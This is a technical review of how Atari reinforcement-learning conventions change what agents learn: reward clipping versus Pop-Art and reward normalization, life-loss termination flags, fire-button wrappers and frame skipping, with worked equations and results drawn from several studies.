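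Hessel and colleagues concluded that clipping must help with more than the scale of rewards. They think counting rewards is a very good heuristic for many Atari games, and that the behaviour it encourages may also make learning easier. They mention that clipping could affect exploration and the agent's willingness to take risks. Clipping may also help by making small rewards more noticeable. In Ms. Pac-Man, an untrained agent eats dots long before it can catch four ghosts in a row. Pop-Art keeps a dot's reward at 1/160 of the fourth ghost's, while clipping makes the two equal, so with clipping the agent gets a strong signal from rewards it can already reach.

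Attributing the remaining gap to the objective assumes that Pop-Art fully dealt with scale, and there are reasons to doubt that. Hessel and colleagues chose the learning rate on an early version of the agent without the adaptive parts, and only checked later that it remained reasonable, which may have favoured the fixed settings. Pop-Art also doesn't handle all scales equally well. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied all rewards in small test environments by a constant. With rewards 1,000 times larger, a standard actor-critic agent scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. With very small rewards, both versions scored close to zero. Atari points are never smaller than 1, so that failure can't directly explain the gap on Atari, but it shows that Pop-Art is an imperfect control for scale.

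The result also differs from the 2016 result, in which Pop-Art and clipping performed about equally. The two studies used different learning algorithms and discount factors. Together they suggest that clipping's effect on the typical Atari score depends on the rest of the agent.

Hessel and colleagues then tested whether the Atari settings carry over to other problems. Without further tuning, they trained the fully adaptive agent and an agent with all the usual fixed settings on 28 simulated physical control tasks. The adaptive agent did much better on average, and it was never worse on the ten tasks where the two differed most.

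This is evidence against the fixed settings as a whole, but not against clipping itself, because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and clipping doesn't change them. The gap must come from the other settings, such as the fixed action repeat, or from a benefit of Pop-Art unrelated to undoing clipping. Reward scaling may help a little even on such tasks. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing it lowered the average score on one control task, acrobot-swingup, from 436 to 383, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Removing it made no difference on the easier cartpole-balance task.

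### Normalizing the rewards

A simpler substitute for clipping is to divide every reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\sigma_G}$$

Here $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the returns seen so far, so the rescaled returns have a standard deviation of about 1. All rewards in a game are scaled by the same factor at any given time, so a ghost keeps its value relative to a dot. This rescaling is common with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method.

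Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) trained PPO and DNA, their extension of PPO, on Atari with normalized rewards instead of the usual clipping. They limited the normalized rewards to between −5 and 5, but report that rewards almost never reached those limits. They matched the other game settings to those of Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN and clips rewards. Over 57 games, the median human-normalized score was 224% for PPO, 311% for DNA and 223% for Rainbow.

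Aitchison and Sweetser report no advantage in clipping over normalization for either of their agents, but they give no scores for a clipped version. PPO's match with Rainbow shows that an agent can do well on Atari without clipping, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because PPO learns differently from Rainbow and they gave it a discount factor of 0.999. They also say that deep Q-learning may need clipping, or some other way of handling highly variable returns, more than PPO does.

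Results from individual games are firmer evidence. In Centipede, with sticky actions and without life-loss termination, PPO averaged 53,676 points and DNA 49,444. Both scores are close to the 49,066 that Double DQN reached with Pop-Art, and at least about nine times what Double DQN scored with clipping. Pop-Art and reward normalization therefore led to similar scores in Centipede when agents trained on the game's points. In Bowling, PPO averaged 175 and DNA 187, well above the maximum of 90 without strikes or spares, although the longer time horizon probably helped too.

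*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rescales rewards using an average from the agent's replay memory. It runs on 118 environments, including Atari, with a single set of hyperparameters. Pohlen and colleagues' compression is still in use. Luo examined Disco103, a learning rule discovered by computer search that achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari, and found that it stores its values with the same function $h$, now with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

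Clipping has nevertheless remained common on Atari. The agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) clips rewards on Atari but not on Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated game levels, so its designers treated clipping as a setting for Atari rather than part of the learning method. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the agent receives the full rewards but stores only their signs in replay memory, which has the same effect as clipping.

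## Treating the loss of a life as the end of the episode

Unlike clipping, which changes how much each reward counts, life-loss termination changes which rewards count. It partly corrects a distortion that discounting causes, but it also prevents the agent from learning how its actions in one life can help in the next.

### Three ways to handle a lost life

Papers often say only that training episodes end when the agent loses a life. That could describe two different procedures, and many researchers use neither:

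| | What the emulator does after a death | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | starts a new game | a terminal flag |
| Flag only | continues with the next life | a terminal flag |
| Lives ignored | continues with the next life | nothing until the game is over |

DQN used the flag without the reset. *Beyond The Rainbow* uses "terminal on loss of life" only for the reset and calls the flag alone "life information".

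Resetting the game when a life is lost gives the same Q-learning target for a fatal action as setting the flag alone, but it changes the agent's experience. Suppose an agent has an even chance of clearing a level on each attempt. If every death resets the game, it reaches the fourth level in one game out of eight. If it has three lives and retries the level after a death, it reaches the fourth level in half of its games. The reset therefore leaves much less late-game experience in the replay memory. The agent also never practises the positions that arise after a death, although it will face them when researchers test it on whole games.

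Castro classifies life-loss termination as a change to the game's dynamics as the agent perceives them. The flag alone does not change how the emulator behaves, but it makes one long game appear to the learner as several short ones.

### What the flag removes from the target

For a fatal action, the flag removes the term $\gamma V(s')$ from the Q-learning target, where $V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the state in which the next life begins. If the fatal action earns nothing, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V(s') = 10$, the target drops from 9.9 to 0, which makes death look much worse. If the agent instead expects to lose points in its next life, so that $V(s') = -10$, the target rises from −9.9 to 0, and dying appears to avoid those losses.

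*Beyond The Rainbow* describes the flag as giving the agent a negative signal for losing a life. The signal is negative only when the agent expects positive future reward, as it does in most Atari games because most rewards are positive. Pitfall! is a possible exception. Toromanoff and colleagues report that random exploration there brings far more losses than gains, so agents end up doing nothing. An agent that can stand still without losing points should never value its future below zero, but its estimates may well be negative early in training, and the flag would then make dying look better than playing on.

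Some agents add up several real rewards in each target before they bootstrap. For these agents, the end-of-episode flag removes any rewards that follow a death, as well as the value estimate. Rainbow, for example, adds up three rewards, so a death after the first removes the other two from the target, even though the agent received them.

### When the flag is harmless

Without discounting, the flag can leave the best policy unchanged. Let $G$ be the sum of rewards in the current life and $W$ the sum of rewards in all later lives. An agent that ignores lives maximizes $\mathbb{E}[G + W]$, and an agent trained with the flag maximizes $\mathbb{E}[G]$. Suppose the expected value of the later lives is always the same number $w$, however and whenever the current life ends. Then

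$$\mathbb{E}[G + W] = \mathbb{E}[G] + w$$

and every action's value differs between the two objectives by the same constant. The agent prefers the same actions either way. With more than two lives, the argument works backwards from the last one, where the objectives agree because nothing follows.

The argument holds only if every life eventually ends. An agent that survived forever would never collect $w$, so under the flag a safe life with no rewards would tie with a quick death, while an agent that ignores lives would prefer the quick death. A frame cap prevents endless lives but breaks the other assumption, because dying early leaves more time for the next life.

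The rules of many games also break the assumption, most commonly by keeping the player's progress after a death. Suppose a player is about to die and can either grab 1 point or open a door that lets them earn 5 more points in the next life. Opening the door leads to a higher score, but an agent trained with the flag takes the point because its episode ends before the next life begins.

Losing a life can also put the player in a better position. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) describes the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors. In a similar hypothetical room, a death returns the player to the doors with the key in hand. Walking back takes 60 decisions, dying takes 5, and opening the door gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$,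 an agent that ignores lives values the walk at $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ and the death at $0.99^{5} \approx 0.95$. With the flag, the death is worth 0. Whether the shortcut is good play depends on what the lost life would otherwise have earned. Neither objective measures this well, because discounting exaggerates the benefit of arriving early and the flag removes that benefit altogether.

Some games award extra lives when the player reaches a certain score. Without discounting, an agent trained without the flag values an extra life at the reward it can earn with that life. An agent trained with the flag gives the extra life no value, because it can only produce rewards after the next death. The flag would therefore also remove the incentive to sacrifice lives for points that earn more lives, as in a known cycle of deliberate deaths in Q*bert.

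### How discounting makes early death attractive

With discounting, ignoring lives causes a problem of its own. Suppose the next life is worth $w$ at the moment it begins, and it begins $T$ decisions from now. An agent that ignores lives maximizes

$$G_\gamma + \gamma^{T} w$$

where $G_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from the rest of the current life. Even if $w$ is always the same, the second term is larger when the agent dies sooner.

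Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a next life worth 10. The agent can die at once, or it can survive for 200 decisions and collect rewards worth 2 now:

| | Die at once | Survive 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lives ignored | $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$ | $2 + 0.99^{200} \times 10 \approx 3.3$ |
| With the flag | 0 | 2 |

If losing a life doesn't end the episode, an agent that discounts future rewards could prefer to die during a slow stretch of a game, when a new life would start among easy targets. Dying early doesn't improve the raw score, because the next life brings the same points whether it starts now or 200 decisions later, and any rewards collected before then are extra. In this case, treating the loss of a life as the end of the episode makes the agent prefer to survive, as the raw score favors.

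In general, an agent that ignores lives benefits from surviving for $T$ decisions only if the rewards it collects meanwhile are worth more than $w(\gamma - \gamma^T)$. With $w = 10$ and $T = 200$, that threshold is about 8.6 for $\gamma = 0.99$, 4.5 for $\gamma = 0.997$ and 1.8 for $\gamma = 0.999$. It reaches zero when $\gamma = 1$. Researchers who use a longer time horizon therefore need the flag less.

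Discounting also makes an early death look cheap when the agent isn't in a slow stretch. Suppose a game has three lives, the player earns a clipped reward of 0.1 per decision on average, and a life lasts 500 decisions if the player is careful. The cost of dying immediately, with $\gamma = 0.99$ in the discounted columns, is:

| | Undiscounted | Discounted, lives ignored | Discounted, with the flag |
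|---|---|---|---|
| First of three lives | 50 | 0.10 | 9.93 |
| Last life | 50 | 9.93 | 9.93 |

Wasting a life removes a third of the game's rewards from the undiscounted sum. If losing a life doesn't end the episode, the same mistake lowers the agent's discounted return by only about one decision's worth of reward. The next life starts sooner, and the 500 missing decisions come off the end of the game, where discounting has already reduced their rewards to almost nothing. For the same reason, an extra life would add almost nothing to the discounted return.

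This could explain the learning difficulty that Machado and colleagues cite as the reason for the flag. Without the flag, the network has to detect a difference of 0.10 between values close to 10, and its estimates are rarely that accurate. With the flag, the difference is about a hundred times larger and is the same for every life, as in the undiscounted sum.

The flag may also speed up learning, even in games where it doesn't change the best policy. It replaces a target that depends on the network's own estimate of the next life's value, which may be badly wrong, with one that is just the reward the agent received for the fatal action. In a game with five lives, the agent gets five of these reward-only targets per game instead of one.

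So the flag adds one difference between what the agent optimizes and the game's score, and this partly offsets another, much as clipping happened to offset discounting in Time Pilot. The flag should help in games where lives are separate attempts at the same task, and hurt in games where later lives build on earlier ones.

### Montezuma's Revenge with and without the flag

Machado and colleagues warn that ending the episode when a life is lost can reduce an agent's performance, citing the 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues. That paper's evidence concerns a single game, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare and rooms are full of traps.

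The agent was A3C+, a version of the actor-critic agent A3C with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar screens:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

Here $\hat N$ is a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for a completely new screen and about 0.001 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100. Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to the game's reward before clipping the total.

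They give average scores after 200 million frames for four combinations of settings:

| | Life-loss termination | Lives ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic game | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, ignoring lives raised the average score almost eightfold. The highest score was 3,600 when lives were ignored and 500 when losing a life ended the episode. Bellemare and colleagues don't find the gap surprising, because losing a life in this game, and in most others, is very different from starting again.

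The deterministic results show no effect, but they are hard to trust because two separately trained sets of agents are unlikely to reach the same average to two decimal places. One of the figures may be a copying error. Bellemare and colleagues themselves call the finding anecdotal, and say that the life-loss signal helps agents reach high scores in some other games.

The bonus probably matters to the result. Without it, A3C averaged less than 1 point in Montezuma's Revenge, so no setting for lives could have made much visible difference to its score. With the bonus, the agent expects some reward almost everywhere, so $V(s')$ is positive and the flag penalizes dying more. That could discourage the agent from crossing dangerous rooms. The flag also leaves out of the return any bonuses the agent might collect in a later life by continuing from where the previous one ended. Both explanations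 fit the result, but the experiment doesn't test them separately.

The bonus formula also shows that an agent driven by novelty can learn to avoid some deaths without a terminal flag at each lost life. If the game sends the player back to a familiar area, where the pseudo-counts are high, the agent loses access to the larger bonuses further on. If the next life begins close to unexplored territory, the agent loses very little. The penalty therefore depends on how much the agent loses by dying, whereas the flag treats either death as the loss of all future reward.

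### Results from other games

Bellemare and colleagues also list scores for 58 games under two sets of conditions. According to their description, one combines sticky actions with lives ignored, and the other combines a deterministic game with life-loss termination. A3C scored higher under the deterministic conditions in 40 games and lower in 15, with ties in the other three. Some of the changes were large, especially for DQN:

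| Game | DQN, sticky actions, lives ignored | DQN, deterministic, life-loss termination |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 86 | 259 |
| Seaquest | 1,181 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Boxing | 66 | 80 |
| Centipede | 4,699 | 1,184 |
| River Raid | 8,935 | 2,365 |

DQN scored higher under the deterministic conditions even in Pong and Boxing, which have no lives to lose, so life-loss termination alone can't explain the gains. Removing the randomness probably accounts for much of the improvement in other games too.

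The drops in DQN's scores in Centipede and River Raid are more suggestive, since they go against that trend. But A3C scored higher in both games under the deterministic conditions, rising from 4,488 to 5,185 in Centipede and from 10,560 to 11,902 in River Raid. If the flag lowered DQN's scores, it didn't have the same effect on A3C.

It is also unclear which settings produced the scores. The list gives A3C+ a score of 142.50 in Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions, but the text gives that same score for sticky actions *with* life-loss termination. Either that entry is wrong or the column doesn't ignore lives as described. The list can't be used to determine the flag's effect in any particular game.

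Castro trained DQN with and without life-loss termination in Dopamine, a software library for reinforcement learning research, using five runs for each setting. He reports that the setting can have a large effect on the agent's performance. This is better evidence that the setting matters than the 58-game list, because the comparison isolates one setting and includes repeated runs. It supports a claim about the size of the effect, but not a general claim that agents play better or worse with life-loss termination.

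*Beyond The Rainbow* tested the flag without a reset on three games, using three runs with life information. It concludes that results with life information are "invalid for comparison" with results without it. Its agent is a much stronger descendant of DQN, so sensitivity to this setting isn't limited to early agents.

The same agent shows that strong play doesn't require the flag, since it matched or beat the human reference score in 52 of 60 games when trained with lives ignored. Its discount factor was 0.997, which would make wasted lives easier to notice. In the three-life example above, dying at once on the first life would lower the discounted return by about 1.4 instead of 0.10, still only about 5% of the loss from dying on the last life. Many other improvements contributed to the agent's scores, so the scores don't show how much the higher discount factor helped it avoid death.

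Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the flag gives an agent an unfair advantage because it supplies game-specific knowledge that can help the agent learn to avoid death. When they retrained Rainbow without the flag, it scored lower than the original paper had reported. But they also added sticky actions and made all 18 joystick actions available, so the drop can't be attributed to the flag alone. The Montezuma's Revenge result shows that the knowledge can also hurt the agent. Comparisons between agents with and without the flag are therefore unfair, though the direction of the bias may differ between games.

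### The fire button after each death

In Breakout and many other games, nothing happens until the player presses a particular key, usually fire. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents can get stuck at this point for a long time, which fills the replay memory with useless experience and makes training less stable. They argue that continuing the episode after a death makes the problem worse, since some games require the key again each time a life is lost.

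The Q-learning target helps explain why such a simple action can be hard to learn. If the rest of the game is worth 10 once play resumes, and $\gamma = 0.99$, then pressing fire now is worth 9.9. Waiting for one decision before pressing it is worth $0.99^2 \times 10 \approx 9.8$. The right action is better by only about 1%, so a small error in the network's estimates can make waiting look best. The screen barely changes until play resumes, so the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

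Random exploration eventually frees a stuck agent. Half of the 18 joystick actions include the fire button. If each of these restarts the game, an agent that acts at random one time in ten escapes after about 20 decisions on average. At one time in a hundred, it needs about 200, or roughly 13 seconds of play. Agents therefore stay stuck longer late in training, when they explore less.

Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that the full set of 18 actions probably makes it harder to learn to press fire, because the agent has more actions to try. This is plausible for learning accurate values, since the network has to estimate 18 of them, but less convincing for random exploration in games where any action that includes fire works. Toromanoff and colleagues regard pressing fire as a legitimate part of the game that a general agent should learn.

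Flagging a lost life as the end of an episode doesn't by itself free the agent from having to press fire, since the emulator still waits for the button. Resetting the game moves that wait to the start of a new game. A wrapper that presses fire for the agent whenever an episode starts does remove the problem. Castro lists such a wrapper among the options in common Atari software, and some libraries switch it on together with life-loss termination. If the wrapper treats each new life as the start of an episode, it also presses fire after every death. An agent trained this way has a different objective and never has to learn to restart the game, so comparing it with an agent that is trained without life-loss termination and presses fire itself measures the combined effect of both changes.

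## Frame skipping: fewer decisions and a different time horizon

Mnih and colleagues used frame skipping to save computation, but it changes the training objective. Discounting and reward clipping both apply once per decision, so changing the number of frames per decision changes how much the agent values later rewards and how it counts rewards that arrive close together. Frame skipping also limits how fast the agent can react.

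### What happens during one decision

With a frame skip of $k$, one decision in a typical Atari set-up works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for $k$ frames.
2. The wrapper adds up the points from those frames.
3. The wrapper compares the last two frames pixel by pixel and keeps the larger value, a step known as max-pooling.
4. The agent receives the pooled image and the total reward, and chooses again.

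Pooling deals with flicker. Because of hardware limits, Atari games sometimes draw an object only every few frames. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) reports that shots in Space Invaders appear only on every second frame. An agent that sees only frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 never sees a shot drawn on odd-numbered frames. Pooling frames 3 and 4 makes the shot visible.

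The 2013 DQN paper describes no pooling, and Mnih and colleagues noticed that a frame skip of 4 made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible. They used a skip of 3 for that game, so the agent saw odd and even frames in turn and the lasers appeared in some of its images. This was the only hyperparameter that differed between their seven games. The change also meant that the agent made 20 decisions per second instead of 15 and that its horizon in seconds was a quarter shorter.

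DQN stacks four images as its input. With pooling and a frame skip of 4, the stack spans 16 emulator frames, or about a quarter of a second, and draws on eight of them: frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. The blog post *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (danieltakeshi, 2016) calls DeepMind's descriptions of these steps "rather ambiguous". Mnih and colleagues write that the network receives "the last 4 frames of a history", which could mean four consecutive emulator frames or the last four frames that the agent saw.

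### The decision problem that repetition creates

Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, treat action repetition as replacing one decision problem with another. In the original problem $M$, the agent acts on every frame and discounts by $\gamma$ per frame. Repeating each action $d$ times creates an induced problem $M_d$ with the same states but different rewards, transitions and discounting:

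| | Original problem $M$ | Induced problem $M_d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for action $a$ | $R^a$, the expected reward on one frame | $R^a + \gamma T^a R^a + \dots + (\gamma T^a)^{d-1} R^a$ |
| Transitions | $T^a$, the probabilities of each next state | $(T^a)^d$, the same step taken $d$ times |
| Discount per decision | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^d$ |

The reward in $M_d$ is the expected discounted reward from holding action $a$ for $d$ frames, and later rewards are discounted by $\gamma^d$ per decision. Any given course of play has the same return in both problems, because grouping the rewards doesn't change their discounted sum. The only loss is that the agent can't change actions within each group of $d$ frames.

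Atari agents depart from this scheme in two ways. First, the wrapper adds the points within a window without discounting them. This hardly matters, because at $\gamma = 0.9975$ per frame, discounting would still leave points on the fourth frame with more than 99% of their value. Second, and more importantly, researchers usually set $\gamma$ per decision, so it doesn't automatically adjust to the frame skip.

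Repeating each action rules out any policy that needs to react faster than the frame skip allows. At a frame skip of 4, an agent can't press a button for a single frame or respond to anything until the current four-frame window ends. If a paddle moves 3 pixels per frame, each decision moves it 12 pixels or not at all. At a frame skip of 30, a decision moves it up to 90 pixels, more than half the width of the screen.

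Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure the cost of this restriction with a quantity they call the price of inertia:

$$\Delta_M = \max_{s,a}\left[\,Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\,\right]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ for one frame and then playing optimally, and $Q^*(s,a^2)$ is the value of taking it for two frames and then playing optimally. The price of inertia is the most value the agent can lose, in any state, by repeating an action for one extra frame. It is small if the agent can easily correct a mistake and large if one extra step can send the player off a ledge. In a problem without randomness where the agent can reverse every action, the price of inertia is at most four times the largest possible reward.

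The loss from repeating every action $d$ times is then limited. For every state,

$$V^*_M - V^*_{M_d} \;\le\; \Delta_M\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^d)}$$

where $V^*$ is the value of playing as well as the problem allows. To see why, imagine an agent that picks the best single-frame action at the start of each window and then holds it. Each window contains $d-1$ forced repetitions, which together cost at most $\Delta_M(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-2})$. The agent can lose that much again in every later window, discounted by $\gamma^d$ each time. Adding up both series gives the bound.

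With $\gamma = 0.9975$ and $d = 4$, the bound is about 300 times the price of inertia. This worst case assumes that every forced repetition is as harmful as the worst one in the problem. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues constructed a problem where the loss reaches the bound, but they expect most losses to be well below it.

### Why fewer decisions can make learning easier

The bound compares perfect play with perfect play. An agent that has to learn makes mistakes, and it makes fewer of them if it decides less often. Suppose its value estimates are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Choosing the action with the highest estimate can then cost a little at every decision, and the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. In the induced problem, $\gamma^d$ takes the place of $\gamma$. Adding this loss to the loss from repetition gives

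$$\text{total loss} \;\le\; \Delta_M\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^d)} \;+\; \frac{2\varepsilon\,\gamma^d}{1-\gamma^d}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the agent's estimates of the optimal values in $M_d$. For $\gamma = 0.9975$ per frame, the two parts are:

| Frames per decision | Loss from repetition, at most | Loss from estimation errors, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $798\,\varepsilon$ |
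| 4 | $300\,\Delta_M$ | $199\,\varepsilon$ |
| 16 | $375\,\Delta_M$ | $49\,\varepsilon$ |

Repeating each action four times improves this bound if the price of inertia is less than about twice the estimation error. It therefore suits agents with inaccurate estimates and games where reacting late does little harm.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expect an intermediate amount of repetition to work best. The bound above doesn't establish this, because for fixed $\Delta_M$ and $\varepsilon$ it only falls or only rises as $d$ grows. Their experiments support it better. They built a grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and more if it falls into a pit, so the pit penalty controls the price of inertia. The best achievable score fell steadily as they increased $d$. But a Q-learning agent with deliberately crude estimates, in which pairs of neighbouring cells shared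 the same values, learned best with $d$ above 1.

They also tested whether discounting more heavily would bring the same benefit. In Acrobot, an agent must swing a two-link arm above a given height as quickly as possible. Without repetition, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.99 cut the average time from about 107 steps to 95.6. Repeating each action five times with $\gamma$ left at 1 worked better, and the best combination was three repetitions with $\gamma = 0.999$. Both changes shorten the horizon measured in decisions, but lowering $\gamma$ also changes the agent's objective, while repetition with a properly adjusted discount does not.

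Hessel and colleagues give two further reasons why repetition might help. One is that it widens the gap between the values of good and bad actions. In the earlier fire-button example, waiting for one decision lowers the value by about 0.10 at a frame skip of 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$. At a frame skip of 1 and the matching discount of 0.9975, the difference is about 0.025, so smaller estimation errors can make the wrong action look better.

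The other reason is exploration. Random actions on successive frames tend to cancel out. Suppose a player moves one pixel per frame, left or right at random. After a second, its typical distance from its start is about 8 pixels if it chooses a direction on every frame, 15 with a frame skip of 4, and 31 with a frame skip of 16. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simulated soccer task, where a defender that chose its actions at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes without repetition and in 15% with 128 repetitions. After training, a defender that repeated each action 32 times did better than one from a team that had won RoboCup twice. A defender trained without repetition did only modestly better than one that played at random.

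### The horizon in seconds

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent's horizon is about $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ decisions. At 60 frames per second, the length of 100 decisions depends on the frame skip:

| Frame skip | Time per decision | Horizon with $\gamma = 0.99$ | Weight of a reward 10 seconds away | $\gamma$ that matches frame skip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 s | 1.7 s | 0.2% | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 0.067 s | 6.7 s | 22% | 0.99 |
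| 16 | 0.27 s | 26.7 s | 69% | 0.961 |
| 180 | 3 s | 300 s | 97% | 0.636 |

The last column gives $0.99^{k/4}$, the discount factor per decision that discounts a reward at any given time by the same amount as 0.99 does at a frame skip of 4.

A longer frame skip therefore makes an agent value delayed rewards more, unless researchers lower $\gamma$. Suppose an agent can collect one clipped reward now or two rewards four seconds from now, and neither choice requires quick reactions. With a frame skip of 1, the two rewards are worth $2 \times 0.99^{240} \approx 0.18$, so the agent takes the immediate one. With a frame skip of 4, they are worth $2 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 1.09$, so the agent waits.

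Hessel and colleagues warn that researchers who change the number of repetitions also need to change the discount factor. Otherwise the horizon changes, which changes the size of the returns and therefore the learning rate the agent needs. For example, a player that earns one reward per second indefinitely has a discounted return of about 1.7 with a frame skip of 1 and 6.7 with a frame skip of 4.

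Leaving $\gamma$ at 0.99 as the frame skip increases may be reasonable, because raw scores aren't discounted and the longer horizon brings the training objective closer to the score. But an experiment that changes only the frame skip then can't separate the effect of slower reactions from the effect of a longer horizon.

### Rewards that arrive within one window

Frame skip also affects reward clipping, because several rewards can arrive during one decision. If the game awards 10 points twice during the same decision, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the software adds the two before clipping and 2 when it clips each one first.

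Common software adds up the rewards from skipped frames before clipping them. Wrappers enclose one another, so a reward passes through the innermost wrapper before it reaches the outer ones. Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, applies the frame-skip wrapper near the start and the clipping wrapper last, so clipping acts on the total. The Atari wrapper in Gymnasium also sums rewards over the skipped frames.

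The rule that clipping is harmless when all of a game's rewards are the same size therefore holds only if no two rewards fall in the same window. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to spread its rewards out. With a frame skip of 16, an agent that hits three targets in one window and none in the next receives a total reward of 1, while an agent that hits one target in each window receives 2.

Whether two rewards merge can depend on where the frame-skip windows happen to start. If the windows start at random times relative to the rewards, two rewards three frames apart fall in the same window with probability 1/4 for a frame skip of 4, and 13/16 for a frame skip of 16.

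Adding rewards before clipping them has an advantage when a gain and a loss fall in the same window. If the agent gains 1 point and loses 100, the total is −99 and the clipped reward is −1, which at least has the right sign. If the gain and loss fall in separate windows, the clipped rewards are +1 and −1, which cancel except for discounting.

A frame skip of 4 merges rewards only if they are less than a fifteenth of a second apart, so the merging probably makes little difference in most games. Longer frame skips tighten the limit of one clipped reward per decision. An agent can receive at most 15 rewards per second at a frame skip of 4, fewer than 4 per second at 16, and one every three seconds at 180. Agents that train on unclipped points avoid this problem because the total includes every point.

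### Frame-skip experiments on Atari games

*Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) is the main evidence for long frame skips. Frame skip strongly affected success in all six games tested, and in two of them a large frame skip gave the best results published at the time. The best frame skip for Seaquest was 180, so the agent held each action for three seconds.

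Braylan and colleagues used neuroevolution, which improves a population of neural networks by selection instead of training one network on value estimates. Such methods usually compare networks by their undiscounted total score. If Braylan and colleagues did the same, the benefit in Seaquest didn't come from a longer discounted horizon. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, 2016) reports their argument that a long frame skip spares the agent from learning what to do in the skipped states and helps it connect states with actions much further apart in time.

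DQN-style agents gave mixed results in Seaquest. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained DQN on screen images. Sygnowski and Michalewski used the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead, with either two or four hidden layers in the network. Their best average scores were:

| Agent | Frame skip 4 | Frame skip 8 | Frame skip 20 | Frame skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, screen images | 5,450 | – | 1,707 | – |
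| Memory input, two hidden layers | 1,360 | 2,064 | – | 2,093 |
| Memory input, four hidden layers | 2,680 | 2,284 | – | 2,044 |

Longer frame skips helped the smaller memory-based network and hurt the larger one. We would expect this from the trade-off between reaction speed and estimation error if the smaller network's estimates were less accurate. But the evidence is weak because each score comes from the best testing period of its run. When Sygnowski and Michalewski retested their best Breakout networks with new random seeds, scores fell by about 30%.

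Slow reactions hurt performance more clearly in Breakout. Sygnowski and Michalewski didn't try a frame skip of 30 because, they report, Braylan and colleagues had found that it leads to "disastrous" performance. At that setting, the agent must hold each paddle action for half a second. Even a frame skip of 8 lowered Sygnowski and Michalewski's best score from about 100 to 83 with the smaller network and from 178 to 103 with the larger one.

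Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also let DQN choose at each decision whether to hold an action for 4 frames or 20. This raised its score in Seaquest from 5,450 to 10,458, in Space Invaders from 1,189 to 2,796 and in Alien from 2,085 to 3,114. The agent chose the longer option in 70% to 79% of decisions, depending on the game. They attribute the gain to the varying demands of a game like Seaquest, where the player can fire steadily at enemies arriving in a line but needs quick reflexes when several attack at different depths.

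Discounting may have contributed to the preference for long actions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe no separate discount for them. If the agent discounted once per decision regardless of the action's length, holding an action for 20 frames would multiply later rewards by 0.99, while covering those frames in five short decisions would multiply them by $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. The agent would then favour the longer action even when both led to the same play.

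Hessel and colleagues avoided most of these complications. They compared agents that repeated every action four times, learned how often to repeat each action (up to six times), or acted on every frame. All three kept Pop-Art and the learned discount factor, so each could adjust its horizon. Across 57 games, learned repetition did almost as well as repeating every action four times. The agent without repetition kept up for the first 100 million frames, then levelled off while the other two continued to improve. In games such as Ice Hockey and Robotank, it improved steadily and then abruptly stopped improving.

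Hessel and colleagues suspect that the agent without repetition explored too little. Another possible explanation is that it had less chance to learn connections between distant events. The researchers trained the network's memory on sequences of 150 decisions, which last 10 seconds when each action lasts four frames but only 2.5 seconds when it lasts one. A shortage of decisions can't explain why the agent fell behind, because it made four times as many in the same number of frames.

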